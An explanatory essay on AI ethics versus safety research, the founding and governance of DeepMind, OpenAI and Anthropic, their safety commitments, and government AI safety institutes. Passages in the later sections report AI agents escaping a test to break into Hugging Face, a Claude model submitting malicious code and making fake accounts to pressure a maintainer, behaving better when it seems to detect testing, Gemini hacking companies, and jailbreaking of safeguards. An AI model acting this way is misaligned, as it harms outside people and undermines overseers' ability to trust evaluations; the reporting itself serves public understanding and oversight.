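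The separation between AI ethics and AI safety also does not show that one field takes people from the other. The combined number of papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so both fields could have grown while remaining separate. Demonstrating diversion would require tracking students or grants that moved from ethics to safety, which cannot be done with a map of co-authors.

The charge also tends to assume that safety research is research about extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked this in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of the mostly peer-reviewed literature up to November 2023. They began with 2,783 papers and kept 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The most common was "noise and outliers", which covers problems such as a classifier performing badly because some of its training examples are mislabelled. The rarest was "undesirable behaviour", which included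 the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

A hospital or a bank could use much of this research now. But the field looks broad partly because of how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. They looked for AI papers with any form of the words "safe", "robust" or "align", which would include work by many engineers who have never thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. They left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people who fear extinction publish much of their work. The review corrects the field's reputation among outsiders, but critics can learn less from it about the community that donors built around existential risk.

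### What governments attend to

Diverting policy would do the most damage, but there is little evidence on whether this has happened, and individual cases point in both directions. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

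Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including some that tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious. They also argue that talk of existential risk is shaping policy. Their examples include a speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction, and a California bill on catastrophic harms. These examples show that the warning reached politicians, but the governor vetoed the bill, and neither example shows that a measure against present harms failed as a result. Bareis and colleagues also count the investor Marc Andreessen among those who brought existential risk into American policymaking, although he is one of the best-known opponents of the idea that AI poses such a risk.

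The international assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs is a clearer case of narrowing. Roytburg and Miller complain that the 2025 edition largely neglected bias and fairness, but the assessment did not drop bias until the 2026 edition. Governments that rely on the assessment now get less information from it about present harms than they did a year earlier.

The broadest evidence comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI model's classification of 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. System security, robustness and failures of governance appeared more often than environmental harm or the devaluing of human work. The documents covered national security heavily and finance and health care less, even though experts rated both of those sectors as highly vulnerable. Most documents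 that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences.

The scant discussion of pollution and lost work fits the critics' account, since both are present harms. But the documents also rarely discussed what happens when many AI systems interact, a typical concern of safety researchers. Hung and colleagues did not test whether talk of extinction caused this pattern. They counted proposals as well as enacted rules, and mostly left out general laws that apply to AI, such as those against discrimination.

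Interest in economic growth may have drawn more attention away from present harms than fears of extinction have. The AI Now Institute describes both the Biden and the Trump administrations as enablers of American AI firms. By one member's account, most people on Canada's AI task force had come to talk about growth, so anyone worried about biased policing or extinction would have been outnumbered.

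### Problems the two fields share

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found seven kinds of risk that both fields study: systems that nobody can explain, misunderstandings of what a system can or should do, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, secrecy about training data, systems that fail when conditions change, and malicious use.

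Ethics and safety researchers often ask different questions about the same problem. When a model is hard to explain, ethics researchers ask whether a person it has turned down gets an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers ask whether engineers understand the model's inner workings well enough to control it. When conditions change after training, safety researchers measure how much performance drops, and ethics researchers often check whether the system has become less fair.

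Other concerns are still studied almost entirely by one group. Ethics researchers study software that manages workers and people's lack of any way to appeal automated decisions. Safety researchers study AI systems that improve themselves and groups of AI systems that collude.

The language of the two sets of papers has grown more alike over the years, and safety papers have shifted more than ethics papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that part of this convergence may come from researchers using AI tools that make everyone's prose sound the same. The list of shared risks is somewhat subjective, because one person labelled all the papers based on their titles and abstracts.

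Roytburg and Miller suggest practical ways for the two fields to work together. Auditors looking for discrimination could use the tools safety researchers have built to examine the inside of a model. The two fields could also share a benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats different groups of people fairly. Developers would then have to deal openly with any conflict between the two aims, which they can avoid while separate researchers test for each.

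## Why did people who feared AI found companies to build it, and have their safeguards held?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that now lead AI development, and people who feared advanced AI helped to found all three.

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Institute's annual summit in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman. Through the summit they met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Jaan Tallinn, who later helped set up Cambridge's centre on existential risk, also invested. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that AI was "my number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease.

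OpenAI began partly as a reaction to DeepMind, which Google bought in January 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later as a court exhibit. Altman, Musk and several researchers launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit laboratory.

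Some of OpenAI's staff came to distrust it in turn. Dario Amodei, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. In 2021 they founded Anthropic because they wanted a company that gave safety more weight. Tallinn led its first funding round.

### The argument for getting there first

The founders shared the assumption in Altman's email that somebody will build advanced AI whatever they do. If so, a careful person who stays out only makes it more likely that a careless one builds it first. Anthropic's founders added that researchers need the most capable models to study how those models go wrong, and that a careful company that succeeds commercially can push competitors to copy its precautions. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

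Critics reply that every new entrant makes the others hurry. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. A careful company that joins the race with an even chance of winning lowers the overall risk from 20% to 15%. But if its entry makes everyone rush, raising the two figures to 30% and 15%, the overall risk becomes 22.5%, and the careful company should have stayed out.

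The evidence on speed mostly favours the critics. Google had built language models comparable to the one behind ChatGPT but had kept them from the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and announced a rival chatbot within ten weeks. Anthropic had finished its first Claude model in summer 2022 and held it back, partly because it did not want to start a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after the race had started anyway. Anthropic's defenders can point to the months of restraint, though critics can reply that it ended when it began to put the company at a disadvantage.

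It is harder to show that the race would not have happened without these companies. In 2017, Google researchers published the design that all these models use, and computing power was getting cheaper. The companies probably brought the race forward by some years, but nobody can measure how many.

The other half of the argument, that careful founders make a difference, is easier to check. If that is true, their companies should keep to precautions that cost them money or slow them down, even when a competitor is close behind. The founders set up quite a few such precautions, and most have existed long enough to judge.

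### DeepMind's ethics board

Before DeepMind's founders agreed to sell the company to Google, they got Google to promise that it would not use their technology for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee it. Google never published the board's members or powers. By later accounts, the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk attended, and a few months later he helped found OpenAI, which became DeepMind's main competitor.

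The founders then spent several years asking Google for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control such a powerful technology. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a committee made up mostly of Google executives would review sensitive work. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. In February 2025 it dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the post that explained the change.

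The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale. Afterwards, Google owned the company and paid for its computers, so the founders could bargain only by threatening to resign.

### OpenAI's charter and its cap on profit

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid this by having no owner. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is a direct answer to the critics, since a company that kept the promise would end a race instead of speeding one up. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was careful enough and close enough, and there is no public sign that it has ever invoked the clause.

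Donations did not cover the cost of computers, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investment. It capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. The directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

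### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used the board's power to dismiss Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" but gave no details. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which offered to hire them. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

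Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal and then signed the employees' letter. In October 2025 he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all of it. He also testified that after the dismissal the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. This seems to be the closest OpenAI has come to what its charter describes.

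It is still unclear whether AI risk had much to do with Altman's dismissal. Lawyers hired by the new board concluded that the previous board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, though OpenAI published only a summary of their findings. Helen Toner, a former director, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

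Whatever the board's motive, the weekend was a fair test of its power. The directors had an undisputed legal right to remove Altman, but OpenAI depended on staff who could leave and on an investor ready to take them. The board couldn't have made anyone safer by governing a company whose staff had left. The directors made their position worse by refusing to explain their decision, and they might have kept more of the staff on their side if they'd had a documented danger to point to.

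### Musk's lawsuit and the restructuring of 2025

Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the non-profit. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the company's for-profit structure undone and $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). After a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

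The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promises, because the jury never had to decide that. The documents are more useful. In September 2017, when the founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit company, Sutskever wrote to Musk that they had started OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to create a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, worried in his private notes that it would be a lie to tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit if they changed its form three months later. OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers quoted these notes out of context, and other emails show that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control.

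In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the non-profit would give up control. Former employees and Geoffrey Hinton objected. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had a say in whether the plan could go ahead. In May 2025 OpenAI said the non-profit would keep control. The restructuring it completed that October removed the cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company and appoints its directors. A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety matters.

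OpenAI dropped the cap but left the non-profit in control, at least on paper. Nearly the same people sat on both boards when the deal closed, so it is hard to imagine one overruling the other. Still, OpenAI had decided to end the non-profit's control and reversed that decision after talks with two officials outside the company.

### A fifth of the computers

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Because this amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips.

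The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike, who joined Anthropic that month, wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Former staff told *Fortune* that the team never got close to its 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had not announced a schedule for providing the computing power or a way for outsiders to check, so the public learned of the shortfall only because people quit.

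### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven of the companies also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and sharing information about risks.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no criteria drawn from these promises, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

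| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the types of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens to understand the technology | 0 |

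Companies did best on promises that also helped sell their products, since every developer wants to advertise what its models can do. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI scored highest overall but failed the criterion on empowering trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection passed.

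These scores could be too low or too high. A company may guard its weights well but have good reasons not to disclose how. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Two people scored each case independently and disagreed about a quarter of the time, often because the promises were so vague. The study also can't show whether a company did something because of its promise or would have done it anyway.

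At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Several missed the deadline. By the end of 2025 METR, which tests AI models, counted 12 companies with a published framework, not all of them original signatories. Google had one, but it published the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul promise. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

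### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It modeled the policy on biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with anthrax than with yeast. If tests showed that a model could, for example, seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need specified protections against misuse and theft before going further, and would pause if they were not ready.

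OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This is the best evidence for Amodei's "race to the top", since competitors copied a precaution that no law required. The policies have also changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. But about a week earlier it had narrowed its security standard, so that it no longer had to protect the model from some employees with access to it.

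In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development even if its competitors did not. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not acted as it had hoped when it wrote the policy, and that no single company could achieve the strongest security measures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It would still consider a delay if it were leading the race and judged the danger of catastrophe significant.

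The first reason applies to any burdensome precaution, and it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and had plenty of competitors, though it is hard to fault if one accepts that somebody will build the technology anyway. OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that it might lower its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protections. A pledge that lapses when competitors ignore it can restrain a company when competition is mild, but it cannot slow a race, the situation people most wanted it for.

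Anthropic (2026) calls the policy "a voluntary framework" and had revised the February text four times by July. A company can improve a policy through revision as easily as weaken it, but nobody outside the company has to agree to the changes.

### The dismissals of October 2026

By 2026 the companies were relying more on outside evaluators. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate how its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems that July, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts of the dispute.

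OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not identify the information or the policies involved.

The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that managers had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with it. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and according to the letter he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. The three also feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly.

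Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages, and both could be true, because somebody can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an investigator a fuller picture. Either way, an employee whom METR questions next year will remember that three people lost their jobs, and will probably check with a lawyer before answering.

Anthropic's relations with METR were calmer but raised a similar problem. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would embed independent evaluators, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR then studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed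 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster, which may well be true, and a company worried about a race has reason to care about that. But readers cannot check METR's conclusions against the removed evidence, and METR itself found that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

### "Not a safe AI company"

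Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, which had published the sentence about extinction that Amodei signed in 2023, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

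More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as David Krueger and Huw Price. All three had spent years arguing that AI risk deserves attention. Rumman Chowdhury, known for work on AI ethics, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The range of signatories shows that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but they could not agree on what a safe company would do.

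*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out three charges that the Center for AI Safety made against Anthropic. One is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic does not deny that its models increasingly help to build their successors, but argues that the danger lies in letting this happen without human oversight. Another charge is that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety policy in February. It did weaken the policy, but "quietly" is unfair, because the company announced the change and gave an interview about it.

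The last charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. In October, someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. It would have overridden much state law on AI. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's lobbying in Washington, said the offices had asked what its published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out provisions Anthropic ultimately wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that people who circulate a bill show what they would settle for. He found the draft stronger than a rival proposal in some respects, weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill.

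In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost and with a safety culture that is relatively strong but still inadequate. A company, he writes, can be both the best of the alternatives "and insufficient to meet the moment". This is probably the fairest short judgement of Anthropic. It is also compatible with the statement, whose signatories object more to Anthropic's claim to be different from its rivals than to its being worse than them.

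A trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic can choose a majority of the company's directors, but this safeguard has not yet been seriously tested. OpenAI's board had a similar kind of independence in 2023, and lost to staff and investors with a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic's employees and shareholders now have far more at stake. Critics told McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, that Anthropic's stock market listing would test its promise to put safety ahead of commercial success.

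### Is the talk of danger a sales strategy?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the warnings are a commercial strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives exaggerate a future danger, whereas tobacco companies defended cigarettes by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. In his view, the exaggeration makes present harms such as discrimination look small and implies that only the people who make the systems can control them.

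His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Musk and other executives signed a letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, and none of them stopped work. American government documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. Yet by September 2023 the president of the European Commission had repeated the warning about extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

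Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Musk, who signed the letter calling for a pause, was then setting up a new AI company and had an obvious interest in others pausing, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign it. A 2016 White House report discussed machines beyond human control but concluded that the concern should have little influence on current policy. Officials may have changed their minds in 2023 because executives frightened them, or because they had used ChatGPT themselves.

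The court records are the best evidence that companies didn't invent the fear. If it were only marketing, the founders would probably have dropped it when they wrote to each other. But Altman raised it privately with Musk before OpenAI existed, and two years later Sutskever was still worrying about an "AGI dictatorship" in an email he had no reason to think anyone else would read. DeepMind also had nothing to sell when Legg gave his interview.

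But people can sincerely believe something that also makes them money. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023 Altman signed the statement about extinction and asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, but by then a licensing requirement might have delayed one of his own products.

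A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through researchers' papers for unflattering implications. Another former researcher there said the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. A company that only wanted to frighten people would not need such filters. These accounts come from one company and are partly anonymous, but they suggest that managers are much more comfortable discussing a large, distant danger that they promise to solve than specific findings about a product on sale. Kayser-Bril is therefore wrong about where the fear came from, but largely right that companies have found it useful.

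### Limits on how capable AI may become

In the autumn of 2026 the companies began to say that none of them could be careful alone. Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI also supported slowing down. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement, though he noted that other forces were still pushing to speed up. At a conference in Berkeley that October, executives, officials and campaigners debated a cap on how intelligent a model may be. Newton (2026) attended and, in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, traced the new urgency partly to the Hugging Face incident. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

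A cap needs something to measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to guess the next token, a word or piece of a word. If the model gives probability p to the token that really comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Averaging over N tokens gives

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

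A model that always gives the right token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

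On 30 November Altman and Brockman backed the idea of shared limits on superintelligence, writing that they would rather never build it than give up human control of the future. They wanted limits even if alignment succeeds, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

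Four days later, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic figures of a kind that companies rarely share and offered to work on common measures. He considers loss very useful for research but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One weakness is that developers calculate loss after the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company at the limit could stop the first stage and put its effort into the second, and the model would keep improving while its measured loss stayed the same.

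A better measure could fix that. But the limits would still depend on each company keeping its promise while watching its competitors, and in February Anthropic had been unwilling to keep such a promise alone.

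## What have governments set up in response?

By February 2026, governments had set up institutes, summits and scientific panels on AI risk, most of them less than three years old. These bodies test models, publish findings and bring officials together, but hardly any can order a company to do something. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause that month, one of its reasons was that governments had not acted as it had hoped.

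### Two reports before ChatGPT

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a committee of federal officials. The report described I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and the fear that people could not control the result. The committee agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

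The committee's argument was better than the AAAI panel's in 2009 because it did not require superintelligence to be unlikely. The committee reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified: deal with AI's existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on the longer-term ones. To help the government recognize when the near term was over, it recommended that officials watch for milestones in AI and that companies warn the government when one was close. President Obama suggested a simpler precaution in an interview with *Wired* that month, saying you would need "somebody close to the power cord".

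Donald Trump won the election a few weeks later, and the White House science office behind the report lost more than half its staff during 2017. Officials turned their attention to China. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that America was not ready to compete or defend itself in an age of AI.

Britain's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, was mostly about skills, investment and growth. But it also committed the government to taking seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", and put a small unit, the Office for AI, in charge of assessing such risks. This produced few publicly visible results before 2023.

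### Why 2023 was different

The order of events in Britain that spring helps to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the scientists' warnings. In late March 2023 the government published a white paper that proposed no new regulator. On 24 April it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to build Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage their safe use across the economy. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public a week later. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. In June, after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Sunak announced a summit on AI safety and chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth was an investor who had just published an article calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

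ChatGPT alone made ministers want a taskforce, and the warnings then changed what they wanted it for. Sunak also had a political motive, since Britain had left the European Union and wanted a subject it could lead on.

In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report to the government on their most powerful models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies had to disclose their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

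The order set its main threshold higher than any model then on the market had reached. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. The first public model to pass it was probably xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order.

Two days after Biden signed the order, ministers met at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. China was among them, although some British politicians had objected to inviting it. The declaration did not commit them to any rules, but both the United States and China had now formally acknowledged that AI could cause a catastrophe, seven years after American officials had judged that superintelligence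 should hardly affect policy.

### What a safety institute does

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. Britain's grew out of Hogarth's taskforce and took over its funding. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had to accommodate it and announced a budget of up to $10 million for it in 2024. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada set up their own institutes within about a year.

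An institute first needs access to a model, preferably before the public gets it. Its staff give the model tasks to test whether it could help someone do serious damage, such as planning a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice computer network. They also try to get around its safeguards with prompts, and run it as an agent to see whether it takes actions nobody asked for. Afterwards they tell the developer what they found and publish some of it, but the developer decides what to do next.

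Access to models was a problem from the start because it depended on the companies' goodwill. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had still not let the British institute test their models before release. Relations improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The British institute has since produced some of the best public measurements of AI risk. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed about 9% of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and about half of them two years later. The institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Figures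 like these show ministers that safeguards are improving but that none is yet good enough.

In July 2026 one of the institute's tests went wrong. Its staff were testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with its cyber safeguards switched off and its internet access left on. Claude submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. The institute says no harm resulted.

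The institute's researchers then replayed the scenario many times and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, which is evidence against the explanation that it took the scenario for an exercise. When the researchers asked the model separately whether such an attack would be harmful, it often answered yes. Its answers to questions about right and wrong were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour, and would have reassured an evaluator who relied on them alone. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

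Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have trained them to behave better, or they may have become better at spotting tests, and the attack rate alone is not enough to tell which. Nick Bostrom warned that good behaviour in a laboratory is weak evidence of safety, and civil servants now have to deal with that problem in practice.

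The incident also embarrassed the institute, which exists to find dangerous behaviour and had failed to contain some of it. Other testers have made the same mistake. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Connecting a model to the real internet can make test results more realistic, but it is riskier the more capable the model is.

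### What survived a change of government

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, ending the requirement to report large training runs. The American institute remained open, but its director left within weeks, and in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

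In Britain, Labour took over from the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute the Conservatives had founded. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, gave it a team on criminal misuse and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Office for AI, which oversaw long-term risk under the 2021 strategy, had already become part of a larger department.

The simplest explanation for these different fates is legal. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, whereas closing an institute means dismissing specialists who are hard to replace and breaking off agreements with companies. But that does not explain why neither new government wanted to close its institute. Both institutes were useful to ministers with quite different politics, because any government wants to know whether a model can help people build weapons or break into banks.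 The American centre also found work in the rivalry with China. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure Chinese model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. (This was one competitor's government testing the other competitor's product, although it published its methods.)

The institutes also did not threaten anyone, since they gave companies free expert testing and the companies could ignore the results. Biden's reporting duty was the part of the American system that companies could not refuse, and Trump abolished it at once. An institute with the power to block a release would have been more useful in an emergency, but it would also have had more enemies when the government changed.

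Both institutes survived by giving up part of their remit. Many American Republicans had come to associate "safety" with political bias, but not "security" or "standards", the words used in the institutes' new names. Testing for biological weapons and hacking fitted those names, but work on fairness did not. In this case, people who worried about present harms lost something, but politicians hostile to that work took it away, not people afraid of extinction.

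### From Bletchley to Delhi

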